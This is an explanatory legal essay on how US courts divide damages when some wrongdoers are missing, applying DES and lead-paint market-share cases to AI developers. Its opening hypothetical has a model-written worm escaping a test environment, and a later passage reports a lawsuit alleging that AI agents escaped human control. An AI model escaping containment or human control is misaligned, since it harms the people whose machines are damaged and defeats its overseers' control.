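# Liability for an AI catastrophe when some developers are absent, insolvent or foreign

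## How a damages award is divided, and why part of it can go unpaid

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets injured people recover money from those who wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, judges have developed most of it case by case, each state has its own version, and it already applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes heavy property damage. The company may be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

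If only one company is at fault, it owes the whole loss. But many AI systems have several makers. For example, one company trains a model, and another adapts and sells it. After a disaster on the scale of that worm, a court could assign each of them a percentage of the damages award but might not be able to make them all pay. A developer may be bankrupt, unidentified, or abroad and out of the court's reach. That developer's percentage is called a missing share, and American states disagree about who should absorb it.

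### Three wrongdoers and a $100 loss

Suppose a jury finds that companies A, B and C together caused a loss of $100, and puts A's responsibility at 50 percent, B's at 30 and C's at 20. C is bankrupt and has nothing left.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the victims collect $50 from A and $30 from B but lose the $20 owed by C, which is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 from any one liable defendant. A defendant that pays more than its percentage can then bring a claim for contribution against the others who are liable. If the victims collect from A, A recovers $30 from B and nothing from C, so it bears $70. If they collect from B, B recovers $50 from A and bears the other $50, well above its 30 percent. The victims receive $100 either way, but their choice of defendant determines whether A or B covers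 C's $20.

Under reallocation, the court removes that element of chance by dividing the missing share among the parties who can pay, usually in proportion to their own percentages. A's and B's percentages are 50 and 30, so A pays $12.50 of C's $20 and B pays $7.50.

| Rule | A bears | B bears | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| Joint and several, victims collect from A | $70.00 | $30.00 | $0 |
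| Joint and several, victims collect from B | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |
| Reallocation in proportion | $62.50 | $37.50 | $0 |

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, fourteen with pure several liability, and twenty-nine, including California and New York, that mix the two. Under the most common mix, a defendant is liable for the entire verdict only if its own share of the fault reaches a set percentage. If that threshold is 50 percent, A could have to pay the full $100, but B only $30. If it is 51 percent, neither company reaches it, and the victims are again $20 short. States also differ on contribution. Alabama has pure joint and several liability but, with narrow exceptions, bars wrongdoers from seeking contribution from one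 another, so A could pay the $100 there and recover nothing, even from B, which is solvent.

### When nobody can tell whose model did the harm

All of this assumes that the court knows who the wrongdoers are, which it might not. Suppose investigators establish that an AI model wrote the worm, and that any of five developers' models could have done it. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) describes the ordinary rule of proof as all or nothing. A plaintiff recovers in full by showing that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the injury, and otherwise recovers nothing. If the five developers are equally likely to be responsible, the probability for each is only 20 percent, so the victims lose against all of them, even though one of the five models certainly wrote the worm.

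Market-share liability, an exception for cases of this kind, makes each maker liable according to its share of the market for the product. Wisconsin's variant, risk contribution, assigns liability by the risk each producer created.

The exception grew out of litigation over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that millions of pregnant women took between 1947 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Hundreds of companies made it. Some of the women's daughters developed rare cancers at least ten to twelve years later, when pharmacies had lost or destroyed their records and few mothers could remember the brand. California's Supreme Court was the first to adopt market-share liability, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The reasoning, in Rostron's account, is that a company that sold 4 percent of the DES probably caused about 4 percent of the injuries. If it pays 4 percent of the damages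 of every woman who cannot identify her mother's supplier, it pays for roughly the harm it caused across all the cases.

That reasoning needs an unidentifiable maker and an interchangeable, or "fungible", product. Rostron shows that courts have used "fungible" to mean that products do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk, without distinguishing these senses. DES came in assorted shapes, colors and coatings, so it would have failed a strict test of appearance. But its makers all used essentially the same chemical formula, so every dose was about equally dangerous, which made market share a sensible measure. If one company's pills had been twice as harmful as the rest, its share of sales would have understated its share of the injuries.

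Courts have applied the requirement strictly. Rostron, writing almost a quarter of a century after *Sindell*, found only a handful of reported cases that extended the theory beyond DES, and they involved five products: mineral spirits, a gasoline additive, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. A 2002 draft of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, was even narrower. Its drafters thought only products with a long delay between exposure and illness were likely to create the kind of proof problem that market-share liability addresses.

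Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that the doctrine suits AI anyway, because a few giant companies dominate the industry, their models rest on similar methods, and some of the damage may surface only years later, as it did with DES. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine outside DES cases.

The weak point in this argument is that models made by a similar method can carry different risks. They are much less alike than products that share a chemical formula. Two language models with the same number of users may differ greatly in how readily they will help someone write a worm, because their developers trained and tested them differently and fitted different safeguards. Market share is also hard to measure when one developer sells access and another gives its model away.

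The fit with market-share liability is better on identification, though for a reason that has little to do with the passage of time. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can log what users do with it. It has no such log for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) observes that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show that a particular open model was involved than if the attacker had used a logged interface. The developer could therefore be unidentifiable only days after the attack. A court that treats a long delay before the harm appears as essential might refuse market-share liability for lack of that delay alone.

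Rostron proposes loosening the doctrine so that, where products differ in risk, courts could adjust market shares using test data or expert assessments, or use another measure altogether. For AI, courts could use tests of what each model will help a user do. No such formula helps a victim who cannot show that AI played any part, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login was stolen may never find out that AI was involved.

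As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied market-share liability to an AI developer. News coverage and legal scholarship record no such ruling, though both could have missed an obscure trial-court order. Most recent suits don't raise the issue, because the plaintiffs know whose product they are complaining about. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers thirteen complaints against OpenAI, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents allegedly escaped human control. The plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order governing the companies' conduct, so there are no damages to divide.

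### When the model is known and many hands shaped it

It may be more likely that everyone knows which model was involved, but many parties contributed to the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies the training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower purpose), a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. The harm is indivisible, meaning that no separate part of it can be attributed to any one contributor, and each party's share is difficult to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes responsibility as spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. It adds that outsiders can seldom trace a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

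A legislature could write rules for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill that the advocacy group offers to state lawmakers, and no state has enacted it. It would treat as a manufacturer the developer of the base model and any developer that materially enhanced the model's capabilities or released its weights. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable and could seek contribution from one another. To set their shares, a court would consider how much each party contributed to the harm, how far its decisions produced the defect, what it knew about the model's risks and how close its actions were to the injury. The bill does not provide for a liable party that cannot pay. Read literally, it would leave the missing share with whichever defendant the victims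 collected from, as in the second and third rows of the table.

The argument that a court can fairly shift a missing share onto solvent developers is much stronger when the chain of contributors is known, because percentages measure different things in the two situations. If the model is known and the harm is indivisible, a court that makes B cover C's 20 percent is making B pay for an injury it helped cause. In a market-share case, B's percentage estimates its product's share of the harm to all victims, and B may have had nothing to do with this particular plaintiff. Making B pay more than that percentage would make it pay for injuries that other companies' products caused.

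### Who goes missing

A foreign laboratory is the clearest example of a missing party. A court can bind a defendant only if it has jurisdiction over that defendant and the plaintiffs have properly served the claim. Even then, the victims can collect no more than the value of the assets they can reach.

A failed company poses a different problem, because a court may have full power over it and still find nothing to collect. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay what it owes judgment-proof, and even a thriving company can be judgment-proof. If a court holds a developer with $5 billion in assets, a figure Ramakrishnan uses in a hypothetical, responsible for half of a $20 billion loss, the developer owes $10 billion and can pay at most $5 billion. The catastrophe has then made the company insolvent, and at least a quarter of the whole award goes unpaid.

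Part of an award can also go unpaid when the person responsible is anonymous, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards by further training and perhaps posts the result under a pseudonym. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that when a downstream party removes a model's safeguards, the original developer's liability should shrink and that of deployers or users should grow. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it shifts liability from a developer that can pay to someone the victim may be unable to identify. The Future of Life Institute bill limits this shift. Under the bill, a developer escapes manufacturer status only by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify, and neither does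 a change that the developer should have known its release would enable.

How much these absences matter depends on whether the missing parties' models are good enough to do serious damage, and the best of them are now close behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of leading open-weight models from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common capability index. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's developer is Moonshot, a Beijing-based start-up (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

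Neither index measures danger directly, and closed developers may have stronger models they haven't released. Still, by early November a downloadable Chinese model was available with a score comparable to that of a closed model on sale in early September. If the closed model was capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, the Chinese model may have been too. A court listing possible contributors to an attack this December would have to include Moonshot. It would also have to allow for any number of unknown people who have since altered a copy of Kimi.

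Under several liability, the victims bear the cost of a missing share. Under joint and several liability or reallocation, the developers who can pay bear it, and their insurers cover them up to the limits of their policies. Lior names Munich Re and Vouch among the companies that offer cover for AI risks. The public could also bear the cost, through a compensation fund that pays without anyone having to prove fault. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) includes such a fund among its three approaches to harm from AI agents. The federal fund for vaccine injuries is a working precedent. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, roughly 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

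## What Sindell, Brown and Hymowitz decided about manufacturers not in court

In the DES cases, many of the possible defendants were out of reach, so American courts had to decide whether victims or solvent companies would bear the loss. Judith Sindell, whose mother took DES during pregnancy, developed a malignant bladder tumor and adenosis, a precancerous condition. She sued a group of drug companies but could not say which of roughly 200 makers had supplied her mother, so the trial court dismissed her case. Only five makers were involved in her appeal when the Supreme Court of California decided *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The justices voted four to three to let her case proceed.

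### Five makers out of about 200

Sindell relied mainly on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California case in which two hunters negligently fired toward a companion and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Neither could, so both were jointly and severally liable. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

The majority in *Sindell* refused to apply the rule from *Summers v. Tice* unchanged because so many makers were missing. Both hunters in *Summers* were in court, so one of them had certainly fired the shot. In *Sindell*, only five of 200 makers were in court, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills in question. But requiring every maker to be present would have ended the claim because, as the defendants conceded, the makers were unlikely to all still be in business and subject to the jurisdiction of California's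 courts.

The majority considered the defendants' share of sales instead of counting companies. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six others had produced 90 percent of the DES on the market. If she could prove that, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the responsible maker was outside the group, no matter how many small companies had also sold the drug. The court held that a plaintiff who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken can shift the burden of proof to them. A law-review comment that the justices drew on had proposed a threshold of 75 to 80 percent, but they declined to require that much and set no figure of their own.

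A maker could still avoid liability by proving that its product could not have caused the plaintiff's injury, which is called exculpation. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. Any maker that could not prove this would owe "the proportion of the judgment represented by its share of that market".

The court also took its justification from the same comment: over many cases, a maker's payments would roughly match the harm it caused. Suppose a maker sold a fifth of all the DES, and 100 women each suffered $100,000 of harm. If every woman could identify her mother's supplier, the maker would lose about 20 cases and pay $100,000 in each, or $2 million. If none could, it would lose all 100 cases and pay $20,000 in each, which is also $2 million.

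### Two readings of one sentence

Sindell made each manufacturer liable for a proportion of the judgment, but did not settle how much a plaintiff could recover when some manufacturers were not in court. If the companies in court had made only 60 percent of the DES, the plaintiff might recover 60 percent of her damages, or those companies might owe the whole judgment and divide it according to how much each had made.

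Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, predicted that the makers within reach of California's courts would bear "effective joint responsibility for 100 percent of plaintiffs' injuries", even if their combined share of the market was much smaller. He thought this unfair to other accident victims as well as to the companies. Someone who knows who injured her may recover nothing if the wrongdoer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and Richardson saw no reason why a plaintiff who could not identify the wrongdoer should face a smaller risk of that.

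In *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984), the Supreme Court of Washington read *Sindell* much as Richardson had. It acknowledged that the opinion was unclear but thought that it "arguably" required full payment. In the court's example, a plaintiff has damages of $100,000 and sues makers that together hold 60 percent of the market, including company X, which holds 20 percent. If X pays for its share of the whole market, it owes $20,000. If the makers in court must cover the entire judgment, X owes a third of it, or $33,333, because 20 is a third of 60. That is two-thirds more than X would owe based on its share of the whole market.

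The general formula is X's own share divided by the combined share of everyone in court. The fewer makers the plaintiff brings in, the more each one pays. With 90 percent of the market present, X would owe $22,222. With 40 percent present, it would owe $50,000. Washington's court rejected California's theory largely because of this distortion, and adopted a rule of its own that begins by presuming equal shares. (It later had to return to the problem of absent companies in *George v. Parke-Davis*.)

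The *Sindell* opinion gave some support to Washington's reading. The majority said that defendants could bring claims against DES makers the plaintiff had not sued. A company that owes 20 percent regardless of who else is sued seems to have little reason to bring such claims. The majority also argued that negligent companies should bear the cost of an injury before an innocent victim does, and that they could insure against it. That argument applies as much to the last $40,000 of the award as to the first $60,000.

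The justification from many cases supports the opposite reading, and it is the stronger evidence of what the majority meant. If X had to pay $33,333 to each of the 100 women in the earlier example, it would pay $3.33 million in total for $2 million of harm. The extra $1.33 million would be for injuries that other companies' pills had caused. The majority had told the defendants that this would not happen, since each maker's liability would be "approximately equivalent" to the damage its own DES did.

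### When too few makers are in court

Because plaintiffs had to sue makers of a substantial share of the market, the absence of some makers could cost a plaintiff far more than those makers' shares of her damages. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), Christine Murphy, who developed cancer at 23, sued only one manufacturer. She offered to prove that Squibb had sold 10 percent of the DES in the national market, and argued that this share was substantial because Squibb was the second-largest seller. The Supreme Court of California held that it was not substantial, because it left a 90 percent chance that another company had made the pills. Murphy therefore could not use the market-share theory. She had also tried to prove directly that Squibb was the supplier, but the jury found that it was not, so she recovered none of her damages, including Squibb's 10 percent share.

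Justice Kaus dissented on this point. He argued that a maker that pays only its own percentage owes the same amount whether the plaintiff sues one company or fifty, so the absence of the others does it no harm and is no reason to turn the plaintiff away. The objection is hard to answer, because a high threshold makes it more likely that the company responsible is among the defendants but does not make a 10 percent maker's 10 percent payment more accurate.

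For victims of an AI catastrophe, the market-share threshold could matter more than the rule for dividing the award. Suppose any of several models could have written a destructive worm, and the only developer the victims can sue has a tenth of the relevant market. A court that followed *Murphy* would dismiss the claim without deciding who bears the absent developers' shares.

### Brown leaves the missing share with the plaintiff

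The Supreme Court of California settled the meaning of *Sindell* in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). It held that liability in a market-share case is several only, so the plaintiff bears the loss when other makers are absent or insolvent. Justice Mosk, who had written the court's opinion in *Sindell*, wrote for a unanimous court. The decision governed at least 69 DES cases pending in San Francisco, in which the typical complaint named 170 or more companies.

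The plaintiffs argued that *Sindell* had already decided the matter in their favor, because defendants who share responsibility for an injury are ordinarily jointly and severally liable and the court would have announced any exception. The Supreme Court of California replied that it had not considered the question in 1980 and that its silence should not be read as a holding.

The plaintiffs also used Kaus's objection to argue for joint liability. If liability were several, they reasoned, the substantial-share requirement would be pointless. The court answered that the requirement was meant to make it less unfair to shift the burden of proof to the defendants. As for the passage about bringing in other makers, a defendant that owed only its own share might still do so to show that another company made the pills, to reduce its percentage by giving a fuller picture of the market, or to have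 help with the defense.

The court's reply about the threshold is weak, for the reason Kaus gave. But his argument supports only dropping the threshold, not imposing joint liability. The court's argument from the purpose of the market-share theory is stronger. Under joint liability, a maker with a very small share could owe the entire judgment, so what it paid would depend on its wealth rather than on the likelihood that it had caused the injury. It would also bear the loss if other makers were bankrupt or could not be sued.

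The plaintiffs proposed that, if the court found joint liability too harsh, it could instead "inflate" each defendant's share proportionally, by just enough to pay the plaintiff in full. The Supreme Court of California called this "ingenious" and conceded that it would be less unjust to the manufacturers than joint liability. But it rejected the proposal because inflated shares would weaken the link between what a company pays and the harm its own products did.

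The figures from *Martin* show how much the three rules differ. Company X again has 20 percent of the market, the other makers in court have 40 percent, and the makers of the remaining 40 percent are not in court.

| Rule | Company X pays | Plaintiff receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, plaintiff collects from X | $100,000 at first, $60,000 after contribution | $100,000 |
| Shares inflated to full recovery | $33,333 | $100,000 |
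| Several liability (the rule in *Brown*) | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The first row assumes that the other makers in court can pay and that each owes X no more than its own percentage of the judgment. X then recovers $40,000 from them and bears the entire missing share of $40,000. Inflating the shares spreads that $40,000 among all the makers in court, which is why the justices thought it the lesser injustice.

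Between 1980 and 1988, *Sindell* could reasonably be read to require reallocation, meaning that solvent companies must cover an absent company's share. One state's highest court thought this the likelier reading. California's Supreme Court rejected it in *Brown*, so reallocation is not California law today.

### New York's idea of a fair share

A year after *Brown*, the New York Court of Appeals reached the same result on the shares of absent manufacturers in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), but for different reasons. Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in the state, which had recently given women one year to bring claims that were otherwise too late. The judges wanted a rule that trial courts could apply to all of these cases.

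The *Hymowitz* court chose to measure each maker's share of the national market. Litigants in California had spent years trying to establish shares of smaller markets and had ended up with national figures anyway. In many of the New York cases, the mother had probably taken the drug in another state. The court also considered Wisconsin's risk contribution approach, from *Collins v. Eli Lilly*, and thought it the most refined, but rejected it because juries would have had to weigh the conduct of scores of companies in every case.

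The New York Court of Appeals used the national market while openly accepting that a company's share of it could be a poor measure of how many New York women the company had injured. A company might have sold a great deal of DES in Ohio and hardly any in New York. The court therefore could not rely on California's justification. It instead based liability on culpability, measured by the risk that each maker had created for the public at large. A company that sold 10 percent of the country's DES for use in pregnancy had created 10 percent of the danger, and it owed 10 percent of each plaintiff's damages.

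If that is the basis of liability, evidence about a particular plaintiff's pills is irrelevant. The court therefore did not let any company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy escape liability by proving that it had not made those pills. Two defendants, Upjohn and Rexall, had good evidence that they had not caused some of the plaintiffs' injuries. Upjohn had made its DES as a soft capsule with a liquid center, and several of the mothers remembered hard tablets. Rexall had sold only through Rexall drugstores, and two of the mothers had shopped elsewhere. Both companies remained liable. The majority wrote that letting a company off because its pill was easier to recognize would be a "windfall", since the shape of a pill does not make its maker any less to blame for selling it.

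The Hymowitz majority applied the same reasoning to missing shares. Liability is several only, and courts may not inflate shares when some makers are absent, even though some plaintiffs will then recover less than their full damages. A maker's fair share is its part of the national risk, and events that are chance from the maker's point of view should not raise or lower it. A maker of white pills therefore still owes its full share when a mother remembers taking a red pill, and a surviving maker owes no more than its share when a competitor has gone bankrupt.

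This argument is tidier than the one in *Brown*, but the two kinds of accident are not quite alike, because a distinctive pill is evidence of who caused the injury and a competitor's bankruptcy is not. They will seem equivalent only to someone who already accepts that a company's liability should depend on the risk it created, regardless of what happened to the particular plaintiff.

### The judge who would have done the reverse

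Writing separately in *Hymowitz*, Judge Mollen agreed with the majority about the national market. But he would have done two things the majority refused to do: release any maker that proved its pill could not have caused the injury, and hold all the remaining makers jointly and severally liable, so that the plaintiff recovered full damages.

Mollen thought this much closer to ordinary tort law, in which nobody pays for an injury they could not have caused. He also argued that although New York had recently replaced joint and several liability with several liability for many kinds of claim, the law that revived the DES cases exempted them from that change. He admitted that a maker might pay more than its market share, but pointed out that it could claim contribution from the other defendants and bring in makers the plaintiff had not sued. He added that letting makers exculpate themselves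 would lower the risk of holding an innocent company liable.

The majority answered that Mollen's plan would base liability on "bare fortuity". Suppose a plaintiff has $100,000 in damages and three companies made the drug. The largest, with 60 percent of the market, sold a distinctive pill and can prove that the plaintiff's mother took something else. The second, with 30 percent, is bankrupt. The third, with 10 percent, sold a plain white tablet and cannot prove that the mother didn't take it. Under Mollen's rule, the third maker owes the entire $100,000. Under the majority's rule, the first maker pays $60,000, the third pays $10,000, and the plaintiff does not recover the remaining $30,000.

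Mollen was right that exculpation is part of ordinary tort law, and of the two rules, only his compensates the victim in full. But the example shows that exculpation and joint liability can work badly together when some defendants are insolvent. Each company that leaves the case increases the amount the others may have to pay, and the last one may remain only because it has no evidence of whether it caused the harm.

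### One catastrophe instead of many injuries

All three courts were dealing with hundreds of separate injuries. The approach in *Sindell* and *Brown* depends on that, because market share is a better estimate of the harm a company caused when there are more cases. If each of 100 mothers took pills from a randomly chosen maker, a company with a fifth of the market would have caused between 12 and 28 of the injuries about 97 percent of the time. With 1,000 mothers, the range would be roughly 175 to 225, which is proportionally much closer to the expected 200.

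A single AI catastrophe is not part of such a series of cases. Suppose again that any of five equally likely models could have written the worm, and it did $20 billion of damage. Market-share liability would charge each developer $4 billion. The developer whose model wrote the worm would pay for a fifth of the harm it did, and the other four would pay for harm their models did not cause. Nobody can expect enough similar disasters, with the same five companies still in business, for these under- and overpayments to even out.

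Having many victims does not make the Californian reasoning fit the worm either. A million owners of damaged computers could bring a million claims, but a single model wrote the worm, so the developer of that model is the same in every claim. The DES plaintiffs' mothers had bought their pills separately, so the manufacturer could differ from one claim to the next. The nearest AI equivalent would be a long series of unconnected frauds or break-ins, carried out by different people with different models, and the Californian reasoning would work there much as it did for DES.

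Under market-share liability, each developer would still pay in proportion to the chance that its model was responsible. This preserves part of the objection to reallocation. If two of the five developers were absent and the court raised the other shares to cover the whole loss, each of the remaining three would pay a third of the loss despite having only a one-in-five chance of being responsible. But the developers would not have the assurance that the California court gave the drug companies, that over time each would pay for approximately the harm it had done.

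*Summers* shows that courts will sometimes shift the burden of proof in a one-off event. There was only one shooting, and both hunters were liable for all of the harm. Geistfeld builds on this in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006). He argues that under both doctrines the plaintiff proves causation against the defendants as a group, by the ordinary standard of proof, and that fairness then limits each DES maker to its share of the group's responsibility. This account does not depend on a long run of cases, and Geistfeld would extend it beyond DES and even beyond defective products. But if the developers in court account for less than half of the probability, the victims have not shown that one of them probably caused the catastrophe.

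The original hunters' rule might even apply directly to a small number of AI developers, though an insolvent developer could affect the claim quite differently from an absent one. If all five developers were at fault and in court, the victims could argue for joint and several liability, which would make the others cover an insolvent developer's share. If one of the five were a foreign company outside the court's power, the victims would face the same problem that led California to devise market-share liability.

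The approach in *Hymowitz* is easier to apply to AI because it never depended on matching what each defendant pays to the harm it caused. A developer creates a risk to the public when it releases a dangerous model, and a court can assign responsibility for that risk even after a single disaster. Under this approach, victims would bear the absent developers' share because, as the New York court reasoned about manufacturers, a competitor's absence does not make the remaining ones more culpable.

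The New York judges in Hymowitz called DES "a singular case" because the makers had acted in parallel to sell an identical product, the injuries appeared many years later, and the legislature had revived the claims. An AI catastrophe might share none of these features. If AI models differed in risk, courts would also need a measure other than market share, though liability would still be based on the risk each developer created.

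The other difficulty is exculpation. New York did not let manufacturers escape liability by proving their innocence, because whether they had the evidence was a matter of luck. Usage logs are not a matter of luck in the same sense, because a developer chooses whether to keep them. If the logs prove that its model did not write the worm, a court would have good reason to release it. But New York paired its refusal to exculpate with a refusal to raise the shares of the manufacturers in court to cover the absent ones. A court that released developers who proved their innocence could no longer say that it was fixing every share in both directions, and it would need a separate reason for leaving victims without full compensation.

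The two decisions bind courts only in California and New York, and only in cases where nobody can identify the product that did the harm. Where the model is known and several companies contributed to one injury, each state's ordinary rules on joint and several liability apply. Many states have never decided whether to allow market-share liability. According to a 2005 draft of the Restatement that Geistfeld cites, no more than twenty jurisdictions had decided whether to allow it for DES, and nine of them had refused. In those nine, a victim who cannot identify the maker cannot recover damages based on market share.

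## Rules that make solvent defendants cover a missing share

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co*, Justice Callow (1984), writing for Wisconsin's highest court, ruled that a DES plaintiff needed to sue only one maker and could collect all her damages from it. The plaintiff, Therese Collins, had developed vaginal cancer at 17. Her mother remembered only that she had taken a little white pill, and by the defendants' count at least 120 companies were selling DES in that strength at the time. Four years later, California made DES liability several only, meaning that each maker owed only its own share.

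### One maker can owe everything

Under risk contribution, a plaintiff had to prove that DES had injured her, that the defendant had sold the type of DES her mother took, and that selling it had breached a legal duty. She did not have to prove that the defendant had made the pills her mother took. A company could escape liability by showing that its DES could not have reached the mother, because it had not sold the drug when or where she obtained it. A company that no longer had the records to show this could not use that defense. If the plaintiff sued only one company and proved her case, she could recover all her damages from it.

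Callow expected few plaintiffs to gamble on suing only one company, because a plaintiff who lost might be too late to sue anyone else, and one who won might find that the company was judgment-proof. A company sued alone could also bring other makers into the case. The jury would then divide the damages by comparing the companies' conduct. It could consider whether each company had tested DES for use in pregnancy, led the other makers or followed them, issued warnings, and kept selling the drug after it should have known of the danger. It could also consider market share, if anyone could establish it. A jury could compare AI developers in much the same way, by looking at how they tested and released their models.

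The court declined to copy *Sindell* mainly because it thought DES sales records were too poor to yield reliable market shares. It also read *Sindell* as allowing inflated shares and objected to them, much as the *Brown* court later did. It could object to inflated shares and still let one company pay for everything because Wisconsin's percentages compare the blame of the companies in the case rather than estimate probability. Callow presumed that a DES jury would divide 100 percent of the liability among the defendants alone.

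An absent maker's share therefore falls on the makers who are present. Suppose C, which had 20 percent of the responsibility in the earlier $100 example, has dissolved and is not a defendant. The jury compares only A and B. If it keeps their shares in the same ratio as before, they pay what they would under reallocation, and the plaintiff recovers in full.

The opinion leaves the result less certain if C is a defendant but has no money. The jury would give C its 20 percent, and Callow wrote that a plaintiff with several defendants should recover from each one in proportion to the jury's percentages. On a literal reading, she would lose C's $20, so a plaintiff would do better to leave an insolvent company out of her lawsuit, and A and B would have good reason to bring it in. But Wisconsin then had joint and several liability for ordinary negligence, so a court might have made A and B cover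 C's share.

### From DES to lead paint

In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended risk contribution to white lead carbonate, a pigment common in old house paint. Steven Thomas had lived as a small child in two Milwaukee houses, built in 1900 and 1905, and suffered lead poisoning. He could not tell who had made the pigment or when it was applied. The pigment came in three chemical formulas, but the court held that it was fungible in all three senses Rostron had distinguished a year earlier. It relied on a toxicologist's evidence that the differences in formula did not change how much lead the body absorbed.

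The manufacturers objected that Thomas already had a remedy, since he had collected about $324,000 from his landlords' insurers. They also argued that they could hardly clear themselves when the relevant period was more than 70 years rather than the nine months of a pregnancy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that a payment from one wrongdoer does not excuse another, and that the companies were asking to escape liability because they "got away with it for too long". Justice Wilcox, dissenting, pointed out that none of the companies had been making the pigment when the houses were built, and that almost all had stopped by 1950. His objection has some force, because a defense that requires records from 1910 is of little use. A jury later found that the pigment had not caused Thomas's injuries, so it never had to divide the damages.

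The decision prompted a wave of similar suits. In one of them, Ernest Gibson, another child from Milwaukee, sued seven companies. One of them, Millennium Holdings, went bankrupt and dropped out of the case. An eighth major producer, Eagle-Picher, was already out of business. Another defendant, Atlantic Richfield, which had inherited a pigment maker's liabilities through mergers, argued that the federal Constitution barred Wisconsin from making it pay without proof that it had caused the injury.

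In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin held that the rule in *Thomas* violated substantive due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary laws. The trial judge relied on *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that charged a company for retired miners' health care decades after the company left the coal business.

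The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling four years later. Judge Chang (2014), in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co*, explained that the reasoning in *Eastern Enterprises* did not bind other courts, because the five justices in the majority had not agreed on which part of the Constitution the law violated. The companies therefore had to show that risk contribution was arbitrary and irrational, which they could not do. Wisconsin had rationally chosen to put the cost on companies that had created a danger instead of on a child who had not, and *Collins* had given the industry two decades' notice. The court also rejected arguments based on procedural due process, the taking of property and interstate commerce.

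Chang added that over- and underpayments would even out across many cases, as the *Sindell* majority had argued. But they would even out only if no company had to cover a missing competitor's share. *Gibson* is therefore good authority for making a company pay without proof that its product did the harm, but less clear authority for making it pay a bankrupt competitor's share as well. The opinion does not discuss that additional payment separately, although the preference for innocent victims over companies that created the danger would probably justify it too.

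### Wisconsin's 80 percent threshold

By then, Wisconsin's legislature had all but abolished the rule. Section 895.046 of the state's statutes, enacted in 2011, overrides *Thomas* and keeps only a narrow version of *Collins*. In FindLaw's text of the statute, a plaintiff who cannot identify the maker must name as defendants companies that together made at least 80 percent of the chemically identical products sold in the state during the relevant period. Total sales include those of makers that have since disappeared. If the missing makers sold 25 percent, the plaintiff recovers nothing, as happened to Christine Murphy in California.

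If the plaintiff meets the threshold, liability is "several and not joint", so she loses the share of any liable company that cannot pay. The text is less clear about the shares of makers outside the case. It directs the court to apportion liability among the companies it finds liable, which could mean that they divide the whole award or only the part that matches their combined share of the market. *Sindell* was ambiguous in the same way before *Brown*.

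The other conditions would probably defeat a claim over an AI model even if a court treated the model as a product. The plaintiff must show that the harm could only have come from a "chemically and physically identical" product, sold without any mark of its maker. Models from different developers are not identical in that way. The plaintiff must also have no lawful way to seek redress from anyone else. If investigators knew who had released a worm, the companies could argue that the plaintiff should sue that person, even if he had no money.

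In 2013, the legislature tried to apply the statute to pending cases. The Seventh Circuit refused to allow this in *Gibson* because the state constitution protected the plaintiffs' claims as property. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court split three to three on the same question. About 170 claims from the years between *Thomas* and the statute therefore survived under the old rule. The Wisconsin Civil Jury Instructions Committee's *Risk Contribution* (2014), a model instruction for negligence cases, covers only suits begun before February 1, 2011.

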